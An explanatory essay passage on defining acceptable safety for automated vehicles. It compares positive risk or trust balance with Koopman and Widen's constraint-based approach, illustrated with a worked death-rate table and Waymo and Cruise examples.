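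A proposed approach called positive trust balance would let a maker release a product with less confidence that it is acceptably safe, though the maker must still expect it to be. Four things must be in place: as much testing and analysis as is practicable, rigorous engineering, field feedback that reduces the uncertainty, and a sound safety culture. The feedback must include near misses, and the maker must act on them without waiting for deaths to form a pattern. Planning to fix bugs after release does not justify a low standard at the start.

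An invented example shows what field feedback contributes. A maker believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its cars have half the death rate of human drivers and a 20 per cent chance that they have twice the human rate. The cars are due to drive a billion miles that people would otherwise drive, and the human rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Choice | Deaths if the cars are good | Deaths if they are bad | Average, weighted by the odds |
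|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the driving to people | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Release and never check | 6.3 | 25.2 | 10.1 |
| Release, and withdraw bad cars after 50 million miles | 6.3 | 13.2 | 7.7 |

Positive risk balance would already permit the second choice, because its average is below the human figure. Feedback lowers the average further and prevents most of the possible disaster. But deaths are too rare to provide that feedback in time. In the first 50 million miles, good cars would cause 0.3 deaths on average and bad ones 1.3, so one death or none wouldn't show which kind the maker had. The maker would have to judge from near misses and other leading indicators, and nobody has yet shown how well these predict deaths in automated cars.

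The other weakness is that a commitment to act on bad news is hard to verify in advance. An assessor can check that a maker collects near misses, but it is much harder to check whether managers will withdraw a profitable fleet because of them. Cruise had the data on its dragging crash within hours, and its managers still failed to pass on the essential fact. A limit on mileage would depend less on trust. If a regulator let the fleet in the example drive only 50 million miles before a review, bad cars would cause on average about 0.6 more deaths than human drivers over that distance. Koopman and Wagner's approach includes small pilot deployments, which work in a similar way, but it doesn't propose specific limits.

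### Safety as a set of constraints

Under both approaches, the test is still whether total harm goes down. Koopman and Widen object that some ways of reducing the total are unacceptable. In their hypothetical example, driverless cars halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a city with 40 road deaths a year, 10 of them pedestrians, that would shift risk from people in cars to people on foot, leaving 20 deaths a year, all of them pedestrians.

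If a study found that rolling slowly through stop signs prevents rear-end collisions, a car that did this might reduce total harm. But it would break the law by design, and its maker would be liable for negligence if it then hit a pedestrian it had not detected. One driving system actually rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until its maker recalled it.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define "acceptable" safety as meeting every safety constraint and showing this with a safety case. A safety constraint is any limit that the people affected require, whether on risk or on another aspect of the system. Positive risk balance could be one such constraint. Others might limit the risk to a particular group, require the car to obey traffic law, or forbid patterns of harm that look minor one incident at a time. Koopman and Widen also widen "loss" to include harm to society, so delaying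 a fire engine would count even if nobody could trace an injury to the delay.

Waymo's record shows why the choice of definition matters. By the company's figures, injury crashes are down by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists, so harm has not shifted to people outside the car. The fleet seems to pass the tests of both total harm and its distribution. It has also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Those incidents barely affect a count of injuries, but they clearly breach a constraint to drive lawfully. American regulators already act more in line with the constraint-based view. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety when deciding whether it has a defect, and California closed the freeways to Waymo without any report of a collision.

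The main difficulty is turning such constraints into tests. A rule about school buses is fairly easy to test, since someone can count encounters and violations, but nobody can demonstrate perfect compliance. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 encounters without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 3,300, so the maker and the regulator still have to agree on a tolerable rate. Traffic law also needs exceptions. For example, a driver may have to break a rule to let an ambulance through, and an engineer has to specify when.

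Fair distribution is harder to test, because the groups can be very small. If road workers were 1% of the injured pedestrians in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have injured about one road worker over the 271 million miles. A crash record of that length could not show whether robotaxis made road workers more or less safe. A maker would have to rely on leading indicators, such as how often the cars lose track of road workers, and argue that these predict injuries.

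Some constraints may not yet exist in usable form. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that courts may establish requirements only later, and that designers can't reasonably assess every such risk in advance. They suggest treating some constraints as limits on what engineers may trade away rather than functions to build. They call their definitions the start of a discussion, and they don't settle who counts as affected or what should happen when two groups want incompatible things. For instance, a residents' association might want robotaxis to avoid its streets, while blind passengers who live there depend on the vehicles.

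If the list of safety constraints is open-ended, a maker could reasonably complain that it will never know when it has done enough, and a regulator could delay a safer technology indefinitely. One way to limit both problems is to decide before release which breaches will stop or restrict the service, and to let later discoveries add constraints for continued operation. The maker then knows what it has to show at release, and the public does not have to accept a harm just because nobody thought to rule it out beforehand.
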